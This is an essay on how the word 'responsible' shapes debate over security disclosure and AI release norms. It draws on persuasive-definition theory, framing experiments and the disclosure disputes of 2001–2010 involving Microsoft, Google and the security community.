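# "Responsible" as a contested label in AI release and scaling norms

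## What the word does, and how to tell whether it closes off debate

"Responsible disclosure", "responsible release" and "responsible scaling" are names for ways of handling technology that could be misused. The oldest term, "responsible disclosure", comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its makers never intended, such as handing over a stranger's files. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is a change to the program that fixes it. Someone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell and when. Since the early 2000s, "responsible disclosure" has meant telling the vendor (the company or project that makes the software) privately and publishing later, usually once a patch exists. The rival practice, full disclosure, means publishing all the details immediately.

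AI developers later adopted the adjective. A trained AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, so "responsible release" is mostly about who gets access to what, and when. Scaling means making models more capable by training them with more computing power and data. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic used the name "responsible scaling" for its policy of requiring stronger safeguards for more capable models.

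Nobody argues for irresponsible disclosure, release or scaling, so anyone who calls a practice "responsible" gains an advantage before the practice has been compared with its alternatives. Critics must first explain that they don't oppose responsibility. How large the advantage is is harder to say. The label may only irritate critics, or it may prevent a reasonable option from being considered. Here, a name closes off debate if the name itself, rather than an argument, makes an alternative harder to propose or defend.

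### Three senses of "responsible"

A person is responsible for an outcome when she has to answer for it, so others may blame her, sue her or expect her to put things right. A person acts responsibly when she considers who might get hurt and lets that affect what she does. Within a profession, "responsible" often just means following the accepted procedure.

"Responsible" can mean careful, compliant with procedure, or answerable for harm, and an actor can easily be one of these without being another. A researcher might weigh the dangers for weeks before deciding to break the procedure. A company that follows every step of its own policy can still have to answer for the harm its product does.

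Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in a hospital's booking software and publishes it immediately because the vendor ignored the last two people who wrote in. The vendor's spokesman replies that people who find flaws ought to be responsible, that responsible researchers come to the company first, and that this researcher is therefore responsible for whatever intruders do next. "Responsible" first means careful, then compliant with the vendor's preferred procedure, and finally answerable. The spokesman has not argued that writing privately to a vendor who ignores letters is the careful course, which was the only point in dispute. He also leaves out that the vendor shipped the faulty code and didn't fix it.

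The researcher could use the same trick to argue the opposite, saying that the vendor is responsible for the flaw, that responsible people don't help vendors hide their flaws, and that immediate publication is therefore the responsible course.

### Praise that stays while the content moves

In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this kind of move a persuasive definition. The speaker takes a familiar word that both describes something and carries strong feeling, then changes the description, usually by making it more precise, while leaving the feeling unchanged. The aim, conscious or not, is to redirect other people's attitudes.

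Stevenson's example is an argument about a mutual friend. One speaker says the friend has no culture because of his limited education and lack of literary references. The other says he has more culture than many better-educated people because of his imagination, sensitivity and originality. Both use "culture" as praise, but the second speaker changes the criteria for it so that the friend qualifies.

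"Responsible disclosure" works the same way. It attaches the approval people feel for careful conduct to a specific set of steps: reporting a vulnerability privately, waiting, and publishing when there is a patch. This precision is useful because a newcomer can follow steps more easily than general advice to be careful. It also means that a researcher who publishes on the first day falls outside the definition, whatever her reasons.

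*Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry by the French language-research laboratory ICAR, makes a good objection to Stevenson's telling of the story. Stevenson attributes a persuasive definition only to the second speaker, but the first speaker is persuading too. Defining culture as schooling and literary references excludes the friend just as surely as the second definition includes him, and it passes for plain truth only because it is traditional and has prestige. The same mistake is easy to make with "responsible". People who published flaws at once had their own view of what a responsible person does, and it was no more neutral than the vendors' view. Spotting a persuasive definition shows you that people disagree about where a boundary should run, but not who is right.

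The British philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that for some words this disagreement never ends, and that it needn't be anyone's fault. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) uses the example of an invented sport, something like skittles, with no scores or judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for swerve. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" because they believe it plays the game best. At any moment one team has the largest and loudest following, and everyone can admit that it is the effective champion without conceding that it plays best. Gallie held that art, democracy, social justice and the idea of a Christian life work in much the same way.

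On W. B. Gallie's account, a concept is essentially contested only if people use it to praise an achievement with several parts, which they can rank differently without contradicting themselves. What counts as achieving it must also be open to change as circumstances change, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Each party must also know that others contest its use of the word and have some grasp of their criteria.

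Responsible handling of a vulnerability fits most of this fairly well. It involves keeping exploits away from criminals, warning the people who run the software, getting the vendor to fix it and letting other researchers check the work. Someone who puts the warning first and someone who puts secrecy first can both sincerely call their approach responsible. Circumstances also change, and a rule that suits software flaws may not suit model weights, because a vendor can patch a program after a flaw becomes public but a developer cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

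Gallie considered the objection that the parties to such a dispute may be using one word for two different concepts, and would stop disagreeing if someone separated them. To rule this out, he added two conditions. All sides must trace their use of the word to an exemplar whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their competition sustains or improves on the exemplar's achievement. Rival democrats can all claim descent from the French Revolution, but it is much less clear what exemplar the rival camps in security would all accept. So some disputes over "responsible disclosure" are probably confusions that would end once the speakers said whether they meant careful or compliant. Others would continue, because defining the word doesn't settle how to weigh the benefit of warning users against the risk of helping attackers.

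Gallie expected people who recognise that a concept is contested to treat rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value" for their own, and to argue better as a result, though he granted that some might give up on persuasion and turn to force. This suggests that the argument over "responsible" is still open while people use the word knowing that others would apply it differently. When a form, a standard or a contract uses it as the ordinary term for one procedure, readers may not notice that they have taken a side.

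### The same game under two names

Experiments can test whether a name changes what people do, and the best-known one uses the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. In one version, from *What does "clean" really mean?* (Engel and Rand, 2014), two cooperators earn 20 cents each and two defectors earn 8 cents each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 28 cents and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player therefore earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate.

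Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The name of the game*, had Stanford undergraduates and Israeli pilots play such a game for several rounds. Only the name differed within each group: half played it as the "Community Game" and half as the "Wall Street Game", with a Hebrew version for the pilots. Beforehand, people who knew the players (residential assistants at Stanford, instructors in Israel) predicted who would cooperate.

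Their predictions failed to tell cooperators from defectors, and the game's name was a far better predictor. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023), which reviews this literature, lists the study as having 48 players, seven rounds and a cooperation rate 34.6 percentage points higher under the Community name. *Radical framing effects in the ultimatum game* describes the American students as more than twice as likely to cooperate under that name. If both figures describe the same choices, then fewer than 35 percent cooperated in the Wall Street Game and fewer than 70 percent in the Community Game. The predictors knew the players well but still underestimated the name's effect. According to a 2012 blog summary of the study, they shifted their forecasts by only 15 to 20 points even when the experimenters drew their attention to the change of name.

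Later results are much less consistent. Ellingsen and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2012 with 448 people and a single round, and found a gap of 18.5 points. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* tabulates eleven naming experiments, and only the original and this repeat show a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Several others found no difference, or a small one in the opposite direction. In the paper's own experiment, with 188 people in Zurich, the name had no effect on contributions to a shared pot in a single round. When the game ran for ten rounds, people gave more under "Community" than under "Wall Street".

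A name might make people want to cooperate, or it might change what they expect from the other player. Ellingsen and colleagues separated the two by letting one player move after seeing the other's choice. The second player had nothing left to guess, so if the name made people want to cooperate, it should still have had an effect. The effect disappeared, which points to expectations. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which people contributed more under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the usual finding, but that difference also vanished once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs. One experiment in Germany did not find the expected increase in cooperation from the name "Community", and *Social framing and cooperation* (Bernold, Gsottbauer and colleagues, 2014) relays a possible reason, which is that the word had unpleasant associations for those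 subjects. A name apparently affects people's choices through how they expect others to respond to it.

A name may change more than people's expectations. *Playing a different game*, by Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, proposes that it also changes how far people see their interests as conflicting. In the Zurich experiment, people's concern for others predicted their contributions most strongly under the Community name, while under the Wall Street name they seemed to set that concern aside.

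An experiment by Engel and Rand bears more directly on a word of praise. They told some players that they were on a team and others that they were competing in a market, and gave a third group neutral wording. Players cooperated no more under the team description than under the neutral one, but the market description lowered cooperation. If "responsible" works similarly, it may add little to a practice that people already thought decent, and have more effect on the practices that the label excludes. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't test praise.

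The other experiment was about punishment. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Mieth, Buchner and Bell (2021) labelled the two choices "I cooperate" and "I cheat" for some players, and "A" and "B" for the rest. After each round, players could spend their own money to fine their partner. Players who saw the moral labels fined defectors more often, even when they had just defected themselves. But the labels raised cooperation only when players could expect their partners to fine them. So a moral label may work by making people more willing to punish those who break the norm. Studying this for disclosure or release would mean looking at who lost credit, access or a job, as well as who changed their mind.

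Security researchers and AI developers, unlike strangers playing for cents, know their subject and can argue about the name itself, so the percentages don't carry over to them. If the explanation from expectations does carry over, both sides can use it. A defender can say that a shared name lets strangers coordinate, because the vendor expects a private report and prepares for one, while the finder expects a patch and waits. A critic can answer that people may then follow the norm because they think everyone else accepts it, even if they would have preferred another.

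### Four questions for each case

Any practice that goes by the name "responsible" raises the same four questions:

1. What does a speaker take for granted by using the name?
2. Which conduct looks improper beside it?
3. Who decides what counts as responsible?
4. Did anyone propose or adopt an alternative, and did anyone punish them for it?

Documents can largely answer the first three questions. "Responsible scaling", for instance, presupposes that scaling will continue in some form, so someone who wants it to stop has to object to "scaling" before she can discuss "responsible". Policies and standards usually show who sets the deadlines, who grants exceptions and who judges whether a developer has kept its commitments.

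Only an answer to the question about alternatives would show whether a name closed off debate, and that question is by far the hardest to answer. Suppose that few people defend full disclosure after "responsible disclosure" catches on. The name may have shamed others into silence. Or private reporting may have worked better, vendors may have started responding to reports, or legal threats may have deterred people. The Stanford experimenters could give half their players a different name for the game and hold everything else fixed, but nobody can rerun the 2000s with the term "private disclosure" to see whether more people would have defended full disclosure.

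Silence is also poor evidence, because a proposal that someone decided not to make leaves no trace. Loud objections are easier to find, and they show that the label did not deter those particular critics, who may have been unusually secure or stubborn. Even a clear case of punishment leaves room for doubt, since a vendor angry about a published exploit would probably have been angry whatever the practice was called.

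The closest thing to a test of whether the word closes off debate is a case where the name changed but the practice stayed roughly the same. In security, "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" largely replaced "responsible disclosure" in official use after 2010. If people found it easier to defend early publication afterwards, that would be some evidence that the word "responsible" had limited debate, though weaker evidence if deadlines or vendors' habits changed in the same years.

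## Microsoft's 2001 essay and the draft standard of 2002

In 2001 a series of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, disrupted networks around the world. Two of the best known, Code Red and Nimda, attacked machines running Microsoft software. At the time, people who found vulnerabilities often described them on Bugtraq, a public mailing list, and many also posted working exploit code.

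Some supporters of full disclosure gave the vendor notice before publishing. In June 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy released RFPolicy, a set of guidelines under which people who find flaws write to the vendor, allow five working days for a reply, and consider waiting longer if the vendor stays in touch and gives good reasons. ITPro Today's *To Disclose or Not to Disclose, That Is the Question* (2001) described RFPolicy as probably the most widely used standard among hackers. The security firm eEye had just taken much the same approach to a hole in IIS, Microsoft's web server software. It worked with Microsoft and published on the day Microsoft released the patch, but critics attacked it for including a working example. Much of the later quarrel was about what a researcher may publish once a patch exists.

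### Culp's argument

Scott Culp managed the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) accused the security community of arming the people who wrote the worms. He granted that the worms needed flaws to exploit and that vendors should ship safer products. But he argued that complex software will always contain bugs, so it matters how people handle the ones they find.

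Culp's main evidence was the worms' code. All five worms he listed (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) exploited vulnerabilities using techniques that someone had already published as step-by-step instructions, and some kept the same file names and exploit code. This is good evidence that the worm writers copied, but much weaker evidence that they would have failed with nothing to copy, which Culp didn't claim. He expected skilled people to go on writing worms, but thought novices would find it harder without published instructions.

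Researchers said that publishing details helped administrators protect their systems. Culp replied that an administrator needs a patch or a workaround and doesn't need to know how the flaw works, just as people can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Researchers also said that a public exploit pushed people to install patches. But vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, sometimes a year before, and few people had installed them. Culp answered the claim that publicity put useful pressure on vendors by warning that if open discussion always led to attacks, vendors would "have no choice but to find other ways to protect their customers".

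Culp's proposal was close to RFPolicy up to the day of the patch. He wanted researchers to tell the vendor, help with the fix, and then publish which products have the flaw, how much damage an attacker could do and how to prevent it, but not how to exploit the flaw. To enforce this, he suggested that customers ask security consultants about their policy on information anarchy before hiring them. Consultants who published exploits therefore risked losing work.

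In the essay, Culp used the loaded name "information anarchy", which he defined as publishing exploit instructions "without regard for how the information may be used". That definition includes carelessness, but he applied the name to the whole practice of publishing such instructions, even by researchers who did so because they had thought about how administrators would use the details. The essay does not contain the phrase "responsible disclosure". Culp used "responsible" only as an ordinary word, asking people to be "smart, prudent, and responsible" and to handle vulnerabilities responsibly.

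### Where the phrase came from

Others credited Culp with the phrase almost immediately. Richard Forno, a security executive, put it in quotation marks in The Register's *MS ‘Security Framework’ is another .NET vulnerability* and attributed the call for it to Culp. McWilliams (2002) made a similar attribution the following March in *Security Bug Disclosure Standard Dead In The Water*.

But the phrase was in use by June 2001, four months before the essay, when Russ Cooper, moderator of the mailing list NTBugtraq, was proposing a "Responsible Disclosure Forum". Its members would decide which details of a flaw to release and when. In August Cooper told Fisher (2001, *Policing the Virus Defenders*) that a large group, perhaps a thousand people, would judge whether each report was credible and serious. The forum would promote people who followed responsible disclosure and "vilify people that overhype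 things".

A similar phrase had come from the full-disclosure camp. In *Submission*, a post to Bugtraq, HellNbak (2000) criticised the Bulgarian researcher Georgi Guninski for giving Microsoft only four days to fix a flaw. HellNbak claimed to support full disclosure, "or should I say RESPONSIBLE full disclosure". HellNbak used the adjective to describe a good way of practising full disclosure, whereas Cooper used it to name an alternative. "Responsible" and "disclosure" are such common words that someone may well have combined them earlier.

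Cooper also made the bluntest attempt to end the debate. *Hacker watchdog group in the works* (Lemos, 2001) quoted the introduction to his guidelines: "You either participate in the Responsible Disclosure Forum, or you're a black hat", meaning a malicious hacker. Cooper added that too much depended on responsible disclosure for people to keep debating it. He distrusted Microsoft's motives and boycotted its security conference that week, so the attempt was not the company's doing. Researchers still went on arguing about disclosure for years.

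### Schneier, the "anarchists" and the question of blame

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied to Culp in *Crypto-Gram Newsletter* in November, describing the danger from a vulnerability as a curve over time (Schneier, 2001). The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, jumps when someone writes a tool that unskilled attackers can use, and falls after the patch is released without ever reaching zero. Both camps want to minimize the area under the curve, but supporters of secrecy try to do so by keeping the curve low and supporters of publication by getting the patch released sooner.

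Schneier thought experience favoured publication. Earlier, researchers had reported flaws quietly to vendors or to CERT, a clearing house founded in 1988, which published nothing until a fix was available. Vendors had little reason to hurry, some threatened researchers, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Once researchers began publishing, vendors began fixing flaws quickly. Schneier also argued that details were necessary, because vendors denied vague reports and dismissed careful ones as theoretical. Demonstration code let outsiders check whether a patch worked, which answers Culp's aspirin analogy, since users can't assume that a patch works. This history is a participant's account and gives no figures, so it can't rule out other reasons for vendors' improvement.

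Yet Schneier accepted the word: "There are such things as responsible and irresponsible disclosure." He favoured giving vendors a few weeks' notice and then sticking to the publication date. He opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, and called it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use exploits. He disagreed with Culp mainly over demonstration code and over whether the researcher or the vendor should control the timing. Culp had compared publishing exploits to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier answered that there really was a fire, and that blaming the discloser was like imprisoning the first person to see the flames. His answer is fair about who created the flaw, but a published exploit, unlike a shout, can spread the harm.

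Some hackers adopted Culp's insult. hellNbak's *A Step Towards Information Anarchy* urged researchers to release the flaws they had been withholding and flood every vendor's security department, in a campaign called "Information Anarchy 2K01". But it also asked them to notify vendors privately first, suggesting five days for a reply and 30 for a fix, and to use "caution and responsibility".

The angriest replies accused Microsoft of shifting the blame. The researcher Brian Martin, writing as Jericho (2001), argued in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* that Microsoft used the word "anarchists" to brand opponents as outlaws and distract customers from shoddy software. Martin thought RFPolicy already covered responsible disclosure, and that Microsoft had merely rewritten it and added a 30-day silence on details. Forno likewise thought the real issue was "vendor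 accountability".

Martin compared two cases. When a researcher published a flaw in Passport, Microsoft's login service, together with an exploit, the company dealt with it in two days. Microsoft took ten weeks to deal with another flaw, in Windows, and the patch then made some systems crash. Two selected cases can't show which practice works better, especially since a company can change its own online service far more quickly than software on its customers' machines. Microsoft's interest in less publicity also doesn't refute Culp's point about copied exploit code.

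### What the unused patches prove

Nobody seriously disputed that patches had existed before the worms struck. This helps Culp's case, because if months of public warnings hadn't made people patch, publicity was a poor way to prompt them. But it also means that requiring researchers to report privately and wait for a patch would have made little difference, since the worms arrived long after the patches. To stop the worms, researchers would have had to withhold exploit details even after the patches came out. That might also have failed, because an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old and patched versions of a program. In the draft standard that followed the dispute, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, Christey and Wysopal (2002) told vendors and customers not to assume that a lack of details would prevent an exploit.

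People had reasons for not patching. Schneier said there were too many patches and many were sloppy and poorly tested. Cooper, who agreed with Culp about the dangers of full disclosure, had argued with Microsoft about the number of patches and thought some administrators were in "patch overload". Culp admitted that patching had to become easier. Christey and Wysopal instead attributed much of Code Red's and Nimda's success to network services that customers didn't need but had left running.

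*Security Experts Tighten Grip on Flaws Process* (Fisher, 2003) reported research by Gerhard Eschelbeck of the security company Qualys, who found that the number of systems exposed to a critical flaw halved every 30 days. At that rate, a quarter would still be vulnerable after 60 days, and 80 percent of exploits were available within 60 days of disclosure. Withholding details for a month would therefore give many people time to patch but leave many others exposed. The figures don't settle whether public exploits made people patch faster, which was the point in dispute.

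### A formal process called "responsible"

On 8 November 2001, Microsoft and five security companies announced a joint policy. Poulsen (2001) reported in *Microsoft Reveals Anti-Disclosure Plan* that members would omit exploit details from their advisories for the first 30 days. They could share those details with law enforcement and with anyone, including clients, bound by an enforceable agreement. Elias Levy, a former moderator of Bugtraq, called this an "information cartel". Marc Maiffret of eEye, which already waited for patches, predicted that researchers who didn't do things Microsoft's way would be told they were acting irresponsibly.

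The companies planned to submit a standard to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. If it passed, they planned to use it to pressure researchers. The plan's chief architect was Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake, formerly a member of L0pht, a hacker group famous for supporting full disclosure. Wysopal wanted the standard to be as strict for vendors as for researchers, and years later he rejected the word "responsible".

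Wysopal and Steve Christey, of the research organisation MITRE, submitted their draft in February 2002. They defined "responsible" as "the recognition of a formal, repeatable process" for reporting, evaluating, resolving and publishing vulnerabilities. This definition equates responsibility with following a procedure, although their stated goals included reducing the risk to customers.

Standards writers use MUST for a requirement, SHOULD for a recommendation that allows exceptions and MAY for something optional. The main time limits were:

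| Time | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Within 7 days of the report | The vendor acknowledges it | MUST |
| Within 10 days | The vendor's security team gives a clear response | SHOULD |
| Every 7 days | The vendor reports its progress | SHOULD |
| Within 30 days | The vendor tries to resolve the flaw | SHOULD |
| After 30 days without a fix | The vendor gives specific reasons | MUST |
| A grace period of up to 30 days, if the vendor asks | The reporter withholds details that would help attackers | SHOULD |

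The timetable for vendors was almost the same as in hellNbak's call to arms, with seven days to reply instead of five and the same 30 days for a fix. The main addition was the grace period, which gave customers time to install the patch before the details came out.

Christey and Wysopal didn't use MUST for any of the reporters' duties. Vendors had to credit reporters who followed the process and accept reports from people who weren't customers. If a vendor missed its deadline, the reporter was supposed to work with a coordinator, a third-party mediator, to announce the flaw. On paper, the draft was stricter with vendors. But reporters were also supposed to grant more time to any vendor acting in good faith, and Christey and Wysopal set no limit on these extensions.

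The 2002 draft also attached consequences to the word "responsible". Parties could skip phases of the process if everyone agreed. Otherwise, "one or more parties may not be responsible, skipping some phases". This applied both to vendors who ignored reports and to reporters who published early. Customers were supposed to prefer vendors who followed responsible disclosure. Vendors could withhold credit from reporters who had bypassed the process, and for some researchers credit was the only reward.

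In another passage, Christey and Wysopal told vendors to expect that "inexperienced or malicious" reporters might not use proper notification. Seace (2002) asked on a mailing list why such people had to be one or the other when they might simply disagree with the guidelines. The passage had left out principled disagreement without any argument against it. Christey replied, "Good point, duly noted", and agreed that people might have a number of other reasons. He and Wysopal had already mentioned one elsewhere in the draft, where they wrote that some reporters avoided vendors after bad experiences.

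### Withdrawal

Guninski, whose four-day deadline had annoyed HellNbak, objected to the whole idea in *Responsibility RFC*, predicting that vendors would call people who reported flaws "RFC compliant irresponsible" to shift attention from their own faulty products (an RFC is a document in the IETF's series). In a recent example, the firm Cigital had reported a flaw in a Microsoft programming tool, Microsoft denied that it was a flaw, and the press quoted experts who called the announcement irresponsible. Guninski added that a vendor whose licence disclaims all liability shouldn't use the word "responsible". This objection concerns answering for harm, which the draft had left out of its definition of "responsible".

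Cooper, by contrast, complained that the draft put too much of the burden on vendors and too little on discoverers, and set no penalties for ignoring it (Fisher, 2002, *Proposal Calls for Quick Response to Flaw Discoveries*).

Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft on 18 March 2002, about a month after submitting it. Members of the IETF's security advisory group had objected that the draft dealt with human conduct, which was outside the organisation's work on technical protocols. According to McWilliams, Christey saw no way to reach consensus on that issue, whatever the draft's merits. Jericho, another critic of the draft, doubted this explanation because the IETF had recently published guidelines on its participants' behaviour and on collecting evidence after a security incident. If the stated reason was true, the IETF never ruled on the process or its name.

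Reviewers had raised concerns about the name, though. Fisher (2002), in *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*, reported that much of the criticism was about whether the definition of responsible disclosure was too narrow, and that some people thought the wording let vendors discourage disclosure. hellNbak, an unlikely supporter, applauded Christey and Wysopal for listening to the community and hoped an organization would take up the standard, because otherwise governments or vendors would write one. Guninski quoted this passage in order to disagree with it.

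In August Christey complained that people had responded almost entirely to researchers' duties and overlooked vendors' duties. Christey also passed on a legal argument that a community standard could protect researchers who followed it and help vendors take action against those who were not responsible, "for some definition of 'responsible'". In another message, Christey wrote that even the 30 days' notice was still controversial in December, with some researchers and administrators wanting less and some vendors wanting more. Ten early reviewers alone had sent 600 comments.

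### The vendors' own organisation

The companies carried on without the IETF. In September 2002 eleven of them, including Microsoft, Oracle, Symantec and @stake, announced the Organization for Internet Safety (OIS) (Internet News, *New Industry Group to Pen Bug-Reporting Standards*, 2002). Christey, who was not part of it, observed that OIS did not offer the open discussion the IETF had provided. Fisher noted in *OIS Releases Vulnerability Reporting Plan* (2003) that the group's first public draft, released in June 2003, built on Christey and Wysopal's document. The new draft dropped "responsible" from the title and was called "Security Vulnerability Reporting and Response Process".

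Removing "responsible" from the title did not quiet the critics. When OIS released version 1.0 of its guidelines that July, researchers complained that vendors would face no penalty for ignoring them. OIS members replied that the plan was voluntary and that public opinion would judge vendors. Thor Larholm of the consultancy PivX called it a "political tool" for blaming researchers who wouldn't follow the vendors' rules. Culp argued that the guidelines increased pressure on Microsoft because they gave researchers options if the company stalled. Scott Blake of BindView, one of the founding companies, thought researchers should be more lenient with vendors because "the stick of full disclosure has worked". His view supported Schneier's account of the 1990s and is hard to reconcile with Culp's 2001 claim that publishing exploits undermined the effort to make vendors act.

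OIS asked for more comments in 2004, and several researchers responded by urging people not to adopt the guidelines. Dave Aitel, a former @stake consultant who ran the security company Immunity, told Fisher (*OIS Fights Internet Danger*, 2004) that OIS was lobbying for a business model that involved removing "noncompliant security researchers" and wanted Congress to make the guidelines law. Wysopal answered that the guidelines explicitly opposed legislation, and that OIS's members did not know enough to say theirs was the best way to handle vulnerabilities.

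## Google and Microsoft reject the name in 2010

On Saturday 5 June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, told Microsoft about a flaw in the help system of Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. An attacker could use it to run commands on someone's computer just by getting them to open a web page. Microsoft acknowledged the report the same day. On 9 June, US time, Ormandy posted the details to two public mailing lists, along with a working demonstration, instructions for switching off the affected feature and a temporary fix he had written.

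Ormandy (2010) argued in *Microsoft Windows Help Centre Handles Malformed Escape Sequences Incorrectly* that attackers had targeted this feature several times before, so there was a significant chance that some had already studied it. He thought Microsoft would have ignored a report without a working exploit, and he had needed colleagues' help to build one. He called "responsible disclosure" PR speak for bug secrecy, which he said forced researchers to work in isolation. For background he recommended Schneier's November 2001 essay. But Schneier had favoured a few weeks' notice, so the essay supports Ormandy's opinion of vendors more than his own disclosure.

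Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos called Tavis Ormandy's publication of the flaw "utterly irresponsible". When a colleague found a hacked website using the flaw to install malicious software, Cluley asked in *Tavis Ormandy* whether the researcher had put his vanity ahead of other people's safety. A commenter on Google's security blog accused Ormandy of cyber terrorism, and an anonymous critic on the Dailydave mailing list asked whether he had broken Google's code of conduct. Ormandy replied, "I am not Google," and his original posting had also said that he spoke only for himself. Microsoft's statement, quoted in Help Net Security's *0-day Windows flaw published by Google researcher* (2010), had described him as "a Google security researcher". Marsh Ray, another contributor to the list, concluded that researchers shouldn't start a discussion with Microsoft unless they meant to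 hand everything over and keep quiet, because the company might retaliate through their employers.

Ormandy and Microsoft gave different accounts of those few days. According to Threatpost's *MS Patch Tuesday*, Ormandy said he had spent five days trying to get Microsoft to commit to a patch within 60 days. Microsoft's spokesman, Jerry Bryant, said the company had told Ormandy on the Monday that it couldn't discuss a timetable until the end of the week, and was surprised when he published on the Wednesday. By Threatpost's count, Microsoft released the patch 33 days after publication, in July. It had been aiming for August but hurried because of the attacks. Supporters of full disclosure could therefore argue that publication got users a patch sooner, though critics could reply that publication was why users needed one sooner. If August meant Microsoft's regular patch day, the second Tuesday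 of the month, the fix would have come 66 days after the report, less than a week later than Ormandy had wanted.

In *Help and Support Center vulnerability full disclosure posting* (2010), Microsoft also warned users against Ormandy's temporary fix, which it called ineffective and easy to bypass. But Microsoft and Ormandy both recommended switching off the same feature, so some of his advice was usable.

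In *Defenders of Faith* (2010), a blog post supporting Ormandy, Talos complains that very few professional researchers spoke up for him, and praises one, Brad Spengler, for saying what the rest lacked the courage to say. This is unusually direct evidence that some researchers held back a view they shared, since people who keep quiet seldom leave a record of it. It can't show that the word "responsible" silenced them, because bad press over a published exploit might have done so whatever the disclosure norm was called. Other researchers became more defiant. In *Microsoft Investigating Windows Security Vulnerability as Disclosure Debate Continues*, Prince (2010) reported that a group calling itself the Microsoft-Spurned Researcher Collective had published another Windows flaw, citing the company's hostility to researchers and the treatment of Ormandy in particular.

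### Two posts in three days

On 20 July 2010 seven members of Google's security team, including Ormandy, objected to the name in a post on the company's blog, *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (Evans, Grosse and colleagues, 2010). They called it "emotionally loaded" because it implied that private reporting was the most responsible way to work and that researchers who did anything else were behaving improperly. They also said, without giving figures or naming companies, that vendors were increasingly invoking "responsible" disclosure to put off fixes indefinitely, sometimes for years, while attackers found the same flaws with the same tools.

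As a remedy, they proposed deadlines for fixes, and suggested 60 days as a reasonable upper bound for a genuinely critical flaw in widely used software. Google would support its researchers if they set deadlines to suit the difficulty of the fix, set much shorter ones when attackers seemed to know of the flaw, and published an analysis when the vendor missed the date. They expected other researchers to hold Google to the same standard, and admitted that Google had missed publication deadlines in the past.

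Google's team kept the word "responsible", however, and proposed to define it as doing whatever best makes users safer. They concluded that leaving a flaw unfixed for years could itself be irresponsible. This is openly a persuasive definition of the kind Stevenson described. A reader suggested "reasonable disclosure" as a name that might counter the emotional pull of "responsible", but Google didn't adopt it.

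In September, Evans and colleagues added that they hadn't meant the 60-day deadline as a punishment for slow vendors. They had asked how long users should go without knowing about a critical flaw when those users might want to switch off a service or restrict access to it. The original post had presented deadlines as a way to get faster fixes, so this was a second justification. A deadline meant to inform users makes sense even when the vendor is working as fast as it can.

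Microsoft responded to the wider argument on 22 July by renaming the practice "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". Katie Moussouris explained the decision in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), where she said she had first heard the term from Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation. She also quoted Chris Wysopal, who had written the 2002 draft on responsible disclosure with Steve Christey and now found "responsible" too loaded. Christey reviewed the idea for Microsoft, as did Brian Martin, who had attacked the company in 2001 for using the word "anarchists".

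Moussouris wrote that most vendors took responsible disclosure to mean telling the vendor "and no one else" until the vendor issued a patch. A month earlier, Ormandy had described Microsoft's definition as telling the vendor about a flaw and letting the vendor "sit on it for as long as they want". Neither description includes a time limit.

Microsoft's policy did change in one important respect. If attacks were under way, the finder and the vendor could publish details before a patch existed, focusing on workarounds and information for makers of protective software. Microsoft also accepted reports through a coordinator or a commercial service that would pass them on privately. If a vendor didn't respond, Microsoft asked finders to try a limited advisory, without exploit code, before publishing everything.

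The rest stayed much the same. Moussouris called the new policy a renaming, "basically founded on the initial premise of Responsible Disclosure". Her colleague Matt Thomlinson wrote in Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) that it was no huge departure, and that publishing details outside the guidelines would still put customers at unnecessary risk. Finders and vendors were to try to agree on a timetable, and Microsoft asked finders to be flexible if it needed longer. Ormandy's posting would have been just as improper under the new policy, because he suspected attacks but couldn't point to one. eWeek's *Microsoft Talks Security Vulnerability Disclosure* dismissed the change as "wordplay".

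The companies disagreed most sharply about attacks that nobody has noticed. Moussouris liked the new trigger because many independent observers can confirm an attack, while whether a delay is reasonable is open to endless argument. But Google's team had pointed to cases in which researchers learned of attacks only after the vendor had fixed the flaw or someone had published it, too late for Microsoft's trigger to help. Thomlinson conceded that limited attacks might be happening without Microsoft's knowledge, but said ten years' experience showed that exploitation became much more likely once details were public. Both claims can be true, and neither company gave the figure needed to choose between them, which is how often attackers already have a flaw when a researcher reports it.

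The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), the clearing house for reports, also preferred "coordinated". It considered "responsible" too vague and thought the word made people focus on who was good or bad instead of how to deal with the flaw. CERT/CC's own pages use the term inconsistently. One version treats "responsible disclosure" as an older name for coordinated disclosure. In another, "responsible" disclosure means that the reporter sets a timetable and expects the vendor to adapt, while coordinated disclosure means that the two negotiate. The vendors Moussouris described had used "responsible" for almost the opposite arrangement, in which the finder waits for the vendor.

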